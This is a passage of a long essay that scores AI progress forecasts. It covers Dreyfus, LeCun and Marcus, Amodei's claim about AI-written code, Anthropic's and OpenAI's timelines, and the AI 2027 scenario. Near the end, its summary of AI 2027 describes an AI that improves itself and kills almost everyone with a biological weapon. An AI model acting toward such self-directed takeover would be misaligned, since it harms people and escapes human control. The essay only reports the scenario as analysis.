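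Even this claim has less support than the number of quoted examples suggests, because the examples overlap. Steinhardt's contest and the tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU, and the olympiad is another test of mathematics. If the tournament's four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If the four outcomes could only happen together, through one general improvement in language models, the chance could be as high as the smallest single probability, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The true chance is somewhere between those extremes. The superforecasters' forecasts still look too slow, but four related misses may be little more evidence of that than one or two independent ones.

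The questions weren't typical of AI either. Researchers design a benchmark to be hard for current systems, so scores start low, and the record can only rise. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 points, but too low by as many as 87.3. Underestimates on a new benchmark can therefore be much larger than overestimates. Well-calibrated forecasters would still err in each direction about half the time, but an audience that remembers only the large errors would think they always guessed low.

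People who know about past underestimates can still repeat them. Cotra warned in 2023 that many experts would soon be surprised again. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports that by early March her January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle was clearly too conservative. She also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked closer. Because she shared her forecasts and then publicly scored them, including the misses, they are better evidence than most of the quotations in this debate, though they are only one person's forecasts for one year.

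Some people cite the misses to argue that forecasters who expected fast progress should also be trusted about the danger from AI. The tournament tested a similar claim, because participants forecast both near-term events and long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risk by 2100, and none were statistically significant. This result covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI, so it doesn't rule out a link between accuracy about AI and views about AI risk. But neither the worried nor the unworried can claim a better record so far.

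Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. When two groups make similar short-run forecasts, the outcome can't show which group is right about the long run. Specialists and superforecasters were also paid to argue for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much.

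The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he does and lose only 0.12 bits to them if he doesn't, about what Christiano would have gained on Yudkowsky.

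## Sceptics' predictions: Dreyfus, LeCun and Marcus

People who expect fast progress quote sceptics' old claims about what AI cannot do. Three of the best known come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Sceptics' claims need the same checks as optimists' forecasts, but they are harder to score because they seldom include a date.

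### Dreyfus and the chess program

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired Dreyfus to assess its AI programme. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND released his critical report over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led the work. In the report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion by 1967 with existing programs. One had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Newell and Simon's own program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote.

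In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. In the popular retelling, he had said that computers could never play chess, and then one beat him. He replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. His wording supports him, as does an account from before the game. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a magazine reported in June 1966 that he contended no computer could "yet" play a decent game.

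Dreyfus's opponents also complained about quotation. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?". In it he examines Dreyfus's claims that Simon had hidden his difficulties and had implied that the chess prediction had almost come true.

Dreyfus's reply covers only part of his paper. He also argued that digital computers could make little progress on problems like chess, which has exact rules but too many possibilities to work through. To choose a move, a program has to judge positions, so its programmer must define terms such as "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, but defining some of those things requires knowing which pieces are in danger. If the programmer avoids this circularity with simple definitions, the program plays crudely;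 otherwise it gets caught in a loop and can't play at all. Dreyfus wrote that the limits would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice", and that significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only prototype.

That prediction was wrong. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer and played well enough to enter amateur tournaments. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov thirty years later, was also digital. Simple definitions of danger turned out to be enough when a program could search far enough ahead to find the move that captures the piece.

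Searching ahead also took less computation than the number of possible lines of play suggests. With about 35 legal moves in each position, the next six moves can be played in 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, ways. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips the lines that can't affect the choice of move, which in the best case leaves about 86,000 (roughly 2 × 35³).

Dreyfus did make a claim of principle about chess, and it turned out to be wrong, but "computers can never play chess" is a misquotation. The encyclopedia article is wrong to say he claimed AI was impossible. In his paper, he thought non-digital machines might achieve it in the long run.

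AI researchers later moved away from the hand-written rules Dreyfus had attacked, and in 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over." He has a good case about the rules. But in his paper he had called everyday language "totally intractable" for digital computers, and neural networks running on digital computers now handle it.

### LeCun's object on a table

In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked his host to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

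The forecast failed within about a year. When people tried the example on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, it answered that the object would move with the table. GPT-3.5 is a fairer test than later models because it learned only from text. Its training data also ended in September 2021, so the answer can't have come from LeCun's interview.

His premise was also wrong, because physics textbooks cover both the effect and the conditions under which it fails. The object moves with the table as long as the table's acceleration stays below *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If *μ* is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared, and the object slides if the table accelerates faster than that.

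People retelling the claim have broadened it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that LeCun had predicted even GPT-5000 would be unable to reason about physical interactions with the real world. This is only a little unfair, because LeCun had named a single fact but offered it as an example of something general. It is much less fair to use the quotation to show that he thinks human-level AI is impossible. In the same interview he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain, though it would take a long time.

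LeCun's general claim was "I don't think we can train a machine to be intelligent purely from text". He argued that text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the world, and that a machine would have to learn the rest from a richer source such as video. The machine would then have what he calls a world model, which he defined in a talk quoted by Brown University (2026) as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. With such a model, a machine could compare possible actions before choosing one.

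By that definition, "the object moves with the table" is a correct prediction of the next state, so the failure of the example is weak evidence against the principle. It is weak because a robot clearing a table needs to predict where every plate will be from moment to moment, and one correct sentence is no evidence that a model can do that.

In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun used examples of this harder kind. He said AI systems couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours, or clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. He had already used the driving example in 2022, which weakens any charge that he was moving the goalposts. That example attracted less attention, presumably because people couldn't refute it by questioning a chatbot.

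LeCun's claim that a model trained only on text cannot reach human-level intelligence may never be settled, because AI companies now train their leading models on images and sound as well. If one of those models reaches human-level intelligence, LeCun can say that it did not learn purely from text.

In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls posting examples of mistakes by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019. LeCun attributed the mistakes to a lack of training in mathematics, while Marcus blamed the lack of a robust world model. Marcus says he stands by his diagnosis completely, and LeCun now holds a similar view. Their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right, because only events can confirm a forecast.

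### Marcus's wall

Marcus published his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. The title is unqualified, but the text says that deep learning "may" already be running into limits to scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, and that it is "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* had already said that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that he had anticipated this in 2012.

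Marcus opens his essay with Hinton's remark about radiologists. He quotes the five-year forecast, leaves out Hinton's caveat that it might take ten, and judges the forecast by whether AI had replaced any radiologists. A fair reader has to treat Marcus's essay more carefully than he treated Hinton's forecast, and check its claims separately from its title.

| Statement in the essay | Position in October 2026 |
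|---|---|
| GPT-3 can't combine information from web searches or reason about basic everyday events | True of GPT-3, but later chatbots routinely do both |
| Deep learning on its own struggles even with arithmetic | Overtaken by 2025, when a language model reached olympiad gold, by OpenAI's account without outside tools |
| AI has not replaced a single radiologist, and people and machines complement each other | Still a good description of the profession |
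| Larger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy | Too pessimistic, though chatbots still invent facts |
| AI is nowhere near a robot housekeeper that can safely act on a wide range of requests | No such robot exists |
| Trustworthy AI will need symbols as well as deep learning | Undecided |

The last row is the essay's main argument. Marcus uses "symbols" to mean codes that stand for things, which a program processes by exact rules, as in algebra. Such rules work on cases unlike any the programmer has seen, whereas Marcus thinks neural networks mostly interpolate between familiar examples. His best evidence was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. Marcus wanted to combine the two methods.

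Critics usually judge Marcus's essay by its title. One reader commented on his newsletter that OpenAI released GPT-4, a significant advance over GPT-3, about a year after the essay. If "hitting a wall" meant that progress was about to stall, the critics are right, and later evidence, such as progress that exceeded Cotra's forecast for 2026, also supports them.

Marcus judges his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" by a different claim from the one in its title. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not get us to AGI. When the interviewer remarked that several people in the field seemed to agree that language models were reaching diminishing returns, he replied that he had coined the phrase in that essay. The essay does argue that scaling won't be enough, but its title doesn't mention AGI, and a technology can fall short of AGI without having hit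 a wall.

The evidence on scaling is mixed. GPT-4 came from a much larger training run than GPT-3 and was much better. After that, companies relied more on other methods, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This shift fits the claim that larger training runs alone would not be enough. But the newer methods are also forms of deep learning, so the shift doesn't show that deep learning stopped improving.

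Marcus's essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that newer methods haven't solved the problem. It relies on a paper by researchers at Apple, who found that "reasoning" models failed on larger versions of classic puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Marcus takes this as proof that the models can't reason reliably beyond the kind of material they trained on. Critics replied that a puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767, and writing them all out can exceed the longest answer a model may give. A model that runs out of room fails the test, but that doesn't necessarily show that it can't reason reliably.

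### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus also made a dated forecast at the end of 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Many professionals can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without invented cases. Another is writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Three are much harder, and involve writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

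The bet has almost fifteen months to run, so neither man can count it in his track record yet. The result will be easy to misquote. If AI manages none of the three prize-level tasks but all of the other seven, Marcus will win, and people may report that AI failed his test even though it passed most of it. If AI were certain to manage those seven and had an independent 10% chance at each of the other three, Brundage's chance of winning would be only 27% (1 − 0.9³).

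### "Never" and "not by this method"

A forecaster who says that AI will never do something can be proved wrong, but can't be proved right by any date. An event with a 3.4% chance of happening each year has a 50% chance of not happening in 20 years, and until it happens, a sceptic who said "never" hasn't been wrong. Once it happens, the sceptic gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score. Optimists who say that AI will "eventually" do something can be proved right but never wrong. Hinton makes this kind of claim when he says that he was wrong about the timing for radiologists but not the direction.

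"Not by this method" is a more modest claim than "never", and harder to refute because methods change. Dreyfus named his method clearly enough to be proved wrong, since Deep Blue was undeniably a digital computer. "Deep learning alone" is less clear. In Nautilus, Marcus counts AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, as a hybrid. By that standard, a chatbot that writes and runs a program to check its arithmetic is also a hybrid. Marcus can then cite the chatbot's successes as evidence for hybrids and its failures as evidence against deep learning. The olympiad result is harder for him to explain this way, if OpenAI's model really used no outside tools.

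Deciding after the event whether the method has changed can make almost any record look good. A sceptic might make twenty claims of this kind and be wrong about ten. If he excludes nine of those ten because the systems that succeeded used new methods, he has ten hits and one miss, and his accuracy rises from 50% to 91%.

But some of those dismissals may be fair. The leading systems of 2026 are not just larger copies of GPT-3, and somebody who said in 2022 that larger copies wouldn't be enough may have been right. A critic who answers by pointing to what AI can do now is treating a claim about one method as a claim that no method would ever work.

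Both sides also fail to separate an example from the principle behind it. In his 2022 essay, Marcus described a test in which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus presented this as a sign that such systems don't understand the everyday world, but a bad answer from one model doesn't show what every later model must get wrong.

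His opponents, conversely, declare the principle refuted when a newer model passes the old test. But the developers may have corrected that particular mistake, or the example may have been in the new model's training data. The table and the object were a better test of LeCun's principle because GPT-3.5's training data couldn't have included his interview. Defenders of a principle, for their part, can drop an example once it fails and say that it was only an illustration.

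Testing models on new examples of the same kind would show more than arguing over the old ones, provided that the sceptic says beforehand what a success would mean. Christiano wrote down beforehand how far a gold medal at the olympiad would change his other forecasts. LeCun named his example in advance, but he didn't say what he would conclude if a model got it right.

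## Dario Amodei on AI-written code and other company deadlines

Sceptics rarely give dates, but the heads of AI companies often do, and their companies hold most of the evidence about whether the dates were right. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Others have since called this forecast false or nearly right, and Amodei himself has called it "absolutely true".

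### What he said and how others repeated it

At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025, the organisation's president asked Amodei what AI would do to jobs. Amodei named programming as the field where AI was advancing fastest, according to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

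He went on to say that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, make the main design decisions, make the new code work with other people's, and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive while they still had those tasks. He also expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, in programming and in every other industry, but he didn't say when.

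The passage therefore contains three forecasts, each less definite than the one before. Amodei thought the 90% would happen, said the "essentially all" might, and gave no date for the third. Like Hinton's comments on radiologists, his forecasts were about what AI could do but came in an answer about employment, so people easily confused the two.

Fortune (2025) reported three days later that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced", although Amodei had left open whether he meant all code. The article quoted the twelve-month forecast accurately and mentioned the tasks left for programmers, but its picture caption dropped the "may" and said that AI would be writing all code by "this time next year". Another news article, published as the six months ran out, reversed the order of the forecasts, saying that Amodei had predicted essentially all code within three months and, at worst,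 90% within six.

### Whose code, and how to count it

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant by "the code". In a conversation about jobs, the phrase would naturally mean all the code that programmers write. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was generalizing from Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt evaluated the forecast as a claim about Anthropic and called this the charitable reading. A commenter elsewhere wasn't sure it was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine work on familiar patterns than at a company building something new. But Anthropic's engineers have the easiest access to Claude and extra reasons to use it.

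Which code is counted matters as much. Programmers "merge" code when they add it to a shared codebase that colleagues use or that the company releases. They also write scripts they run once and discard. If an engineer merges 1,000 lines in a week and AI wrote 500 of them, AI's share of the merged code is 50%. If AI also wrote 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts for her, its share of all her code is 4,500 out of 5,000 lines, or 90%, although the finished product is the same.

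Greenblatt's estimates for Anthropic were similar to those in the example. Just over seven months after the forecast, he thought AI wrote about half of the merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all code that was at all useful. He did not claim to have measured the 50% figure, and readers can't check it because he relied on private conversations with employees as well as public statements.

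The evidence about code written outside Anthropic is weaker. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast after six months, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a poor substitute for measurement, but even if the true figures were twice as high, the forecast would have failed for the world as a whole.

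Some people outside Anthropic had reached 90% AI-written code, at least on particular projects. Armin Ronacher, who created the web-development tool Flask, reported that AI had written more than 90% of one infrastructure component at his new company. Willison (2025) took this seriously because until then the people making such claims had mostly been selling AI tools. The head of the start-up investor Y Combinator said about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group had at least 95% AI-written code. These were new companies with new codebases, so their figures are weak evidence of how much code AI writes at, for example, a bank maintaining programs from the 1990s.

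### "Absolutely true now"

In September 2025, as the six months ended, Amodei said "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. But if the share was only 70%, the forecast would have failed regardless of how many engineers Anthropic kept.

The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei replied, "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, leaves out that qualification. Greenblatt doesn't blame journalists for this, since Amodei made the strong claim himself and never clearly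 withdrew it.

Amodei also said that teams had become roughly ten times as productive, and that a company whose code was 90% AI-written would usually need at least as many engineers. A tenfold gain would be expected if engineers only wrote code and every line were as useful as before. If they spend 40% of their time writing code and AI removes nine tenths of that work, they finish in 64% of the time, or about 1.6 times as fast. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic's employees reported a still smaller speed-up of 20% to 40% in results that Anthropic published with its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

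By early 2026 Amodei was describing the forecast more carefully. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that it had been about lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". *Dario Amodei*, Patel's transcript of the interview, includes his list of increasingly difficult milestones: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. Patel had just pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense, so the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of productivity.

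This is a good answer to people who thought Amodei had predicted mass layoffs, because the original passage lists the work he expected people to keep. It doesn't address Greenblatt's criticism, because he also counted lines of code and found that AI had written only about half of them.

### The company figures of 2026

Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, went further than Amodei. In January 2026 he said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, and he had written none himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). By June he had written none for eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*).

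That same month, Anthropic published a lower figure with a clearer definition. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had passed 90%, so the figure suggests that it had still not reached 90% of merged code fourteen months after the forecast. Cherny's remark about his own work could still be true, because he runs the team that builds the tool. His remark about the whole company is hard to reconcile with the official figure unless he was counting something else.

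Google said in April 2026 that AI accounted for 75% of its new code. "New" code and "merged" code may differ, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the companies. Both companies also sell AI programming tools, and each counted its own code. But if Google was at 75% a year after the forecast, AI was very unlikely to account for 90% of code worldwide by then.

### The score on each reading

| What counts | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
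|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Not met | Not met |
| Merged code across Anthropic | Not met | Probably not met |
| Everything written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly met | Possibly met |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Met | Met, if Cherny's account is right |
| Software work done without a person | Not met | Not met |

Many people judged Amodei by the test in the bottom row, which he never proposed. He fell back on the test in the fourth row when Benioff questioned him, but it is too generous, because listeners in March 2025 would not have taken "the code" to mean only the code of certain teams. If the forecast was about Anthropic at all, the second row is the fairest test.

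Greenblatt also took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, and so about a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months. At 65%, Amodei's Brier score is 0.42 if the forecast failed and 0.12 if it came true, so judging it to have failed more than triples his penalty. Greenblatt estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which implies that he would have given the forecast slightly less than a 30% chance. In October 2025 he expected Anthropic to reach the level Amodei had predicted between nine and fifteen months after the forecast. Anthropic's May figure suggests that this was, if anything, a little early too.

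The twelve-month forecast is harder to score because it includes the word "may". If Amodei meant a 40% chance, his Brier score for a miss would be 0.16. In the Fortune caption the forecast is a certainty, so the same miss would score 1.00.

His forecast looks better when judged by the size of the change, since a rise from low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months is much closer to what he described than to no change. The blogger John Gruber had put the date in his calendar, expecting to laugh at the forecast a year later. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he decides instead that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". Greenblatt objected less to the forecast than to Amodei's failure to admit that it had missed its date. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about a simple percentage at his own company, and he asked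 Anthropic to publish the number and explain precisely how it was measured.

### A dispute over whether he made the forecast

On the Effective Altruism Forum, people argued about whether Amodei had made his forecast at all, whereas Kurzweil's graders had the same text and disagreed about what it meant. One commenter complained that when he brought up Amodei's failed forecast, the only response was to deny that Amodei had ever made it. This is the commenter's own account of the exchange, but the transcript shows that Amodei did make the forecast.

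In another exchange on the forum, the same critic said that Amodei had meant all code, and that narrowing the forecast to Anthropic afterwards was dishonest. Someone replied that he had understood it at the time as a forecast about Anthropic, because of the words "what we are finding". The critic answered that if Amodei had used the same words about AI writing 90 percent of grant applications, nobody would have thought he meant only Anthropic's. The critic also argued that if the forecast had only ever been about Anthropic, Amodei would have had no need, in defending it, to mention other companies or concede that "some people" thought it was wrong.

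The critic's argument is stronger, though not conclusive. Amodei's later defence is weak evidence of what he meant in March, because by then he had a reason to choose the reading that suited him. The ambiguity may also explain the flat denials. Someone who thought the forecast was about Anthropic could honestly say that Amodei never predicted AI would write 90% of the world's code by September, and the critic would take this as a denial that Amodei had predicted anything.

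At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a new and much bolder forecast. He said that "we might be 6 to 12 months away" from a model doing most or all of what software engineers do "end-to-end". Doing the whole job is several steps further along his own scale than writing 90% of the lines. He hedged the forecast with "might", and its period runs from July 2026 to January 2027. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, a forum essay, says that the earlier prediction "just reset", but it is a mistake to treat every later forecast by Amodei as the old one with a new date.

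### Powerful AI by early 2027

In late 2025, when Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", he knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. Anthropic had published the forecast in March 2025, when it announced its recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this view to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

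Amodei is more cautious in the essay, where he says that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the document it submitted, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt noticed that the announcement was worded more strongly than either. Anthropic itself had changed its chief executive's "could" to "we expect", the kind of change that critics usually accuse journalists of making.

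Amodei gave a probability for a very similar event that same month, in the talk where he made the forecast about code. He told the Council on Foreign Relations he was 70% or 80% confident that in "another two years, three years, maybe four" AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any work a person can do remotely. If he had split a 75% chance equally among those three dates, he would have given only 25% to the first, March 2027. He may therefore have thought powerful AI was unlikely by early 2027.

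Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Nobody could check "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" directly, so Greenblatt worked out what such a system would need to be able to do. It could run AI research and development with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories in most fields, and do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider the forecast clearly refuted if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The first is the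 easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. The other two could take longer, because an AI needs time to learn how a particular business works, and a company might keep its best system to itself.

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, since "we expect" suggests more than that and "could" suggests less. His own estimate was about 6%. His forecast will score 0.9 bits better than a 50% forecast if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, and 3.1 bits worse if it does. He accepted that one miss would not discredit Anthropic if it had meant 50%, provided that it admitted the miss and changed its view.

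He mainly relied on the length of software tasks that AI can complete half of the time, which the research group METR measures by how long the tasks take a skilled person. On the trend he was using, this would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026. Powerful AI by March 2027 would need far faster progress. Greenblatt sketched a schedule for it, partly by compressing the one in the scenario *AI 2027*:

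| | What early 2027 would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Two-week tasks, with research engineers working almost three times as fast |
| September 2026 | Tasks of many months, with engineers five times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |

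Greenblatt expected the world in December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. He also committed to raising his 6% to about 15% if the June milestones were met. His estimate would still be low because he expected AI to take a long time to learn the last few skills.

On the measure Greenblatt trusted most, AI improved faster than he expected. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its task length at 16 hours or more, about nine months ahead of his trend. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which was only a guess, was to halve METR's figure for tasks inside an AI company. That gives at least eight hours, or a working day, which is the March milestone on the fast schedule. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so we can't use them to tell whether AI kept to the schedule after that.

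Other evidence from 2026 points to a later date. Anthropic said in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The rise is very fast, but the schedule requires virtually all of the work by February 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly its original view. In May 2026 he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement. On Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI must be able to do that, so Clark's numbers are hard to reconcile with saying "we expect" powerful AI in early 2027.

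Amodei's statements in the Patel interview are compatible with powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 or later. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and Patel asked why he thought it was one year away instead of ten. Amodei also said that AI would be able to do programming from start to finish in one or two years. If 2027 passes without powerful AI, critics will be able to quote Anthropic's "we expect", and defenders Amodei's ten years.

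### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented these as internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt couldn't tell how much the 2028 date was a prediction rather than an ambition.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, its systems now did this. The news site Help Net Security pointed out that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction,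 so this is consistent with the announcement, but it makes "intern" a more accurate word than "automated".

OpenAI's goal was easier to judge than Amodei's forecast of 90% AI-written code, because the company said what kind of task it meant and how long a person would need for it. But the verdict is less secure than the one on the mathematics olympiad, because OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result. For the olympiad, people outside the companies had set the problems, and Christiano had published his terms years in advance.

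Unlike most outside forecasters, a company can also make its own forecast come true. OpenAI could put more researchers and computing power into the intern as September approached. Greenblatt noted a similar effect at Anthropic, where engineers may use Claude as much as possible partly to learn how to work with it and to test it. This would raise Claude's share of the code without adding much to what the engineers produce. When such a forecast succeeds, it is good evidence that the company can deliver what it plans, but weaker evidence about its dates for things nobody yet knows how to build, including OpenAI's automated researcher of March 2028.

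## AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

When Greenblatt worked out how fast AI would have to improve to meet Anthropic's forecast, he took part of his schedule from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 as a story with dated events and two endings. In it, a company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over nearly all coding early in 2027, then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and things go well, partly by luck.

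Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By the following January, newspapers were reporting that its authors had delayed their date by years. The authors had moved their dates by much less than the reports implied, and when it was published, none of them thought AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

### Where the year came from

The lead author of *AI 2027* was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. They kept the story's original dates because changing them would have been "a pretty large amount of work" and the whole team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

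The front page of AI 2027 called the scenario "our best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like and said, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also noted that the heads of three AI companies had predicted AGI within five years. In their launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were "highly uncertain". But the front page did not explain until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after launch, that 2027 was the authors' mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

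The medians were in a supplement to the story, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes and missing factors in the model. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the supplement, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, and its version had a median of 2032. A graph at the top of the supplement showed the three sets of forecasts together, but people who read only the story wouldn't have seen the disagreement.

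### What the models could support

In mid-2025, a critic who writes as titotal criticized the timelines model in detail, mainly for how it extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Lifland had given a 45% chance that this length would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Titotal objected that no data supported this and that the particular curve was arbitrary.

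The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks in April 2025, and the task length first doubles in five months. Reaching 1,024 hours, about half a working year, takes ten doublings. If every doubling takes five months, AI gets there after 50 months, in June 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI gets there after 33 months, around the end of 2027, and the task length becomes infinite after 50 months. The measurements available in early 2025 were not enough to tell which curve was right.

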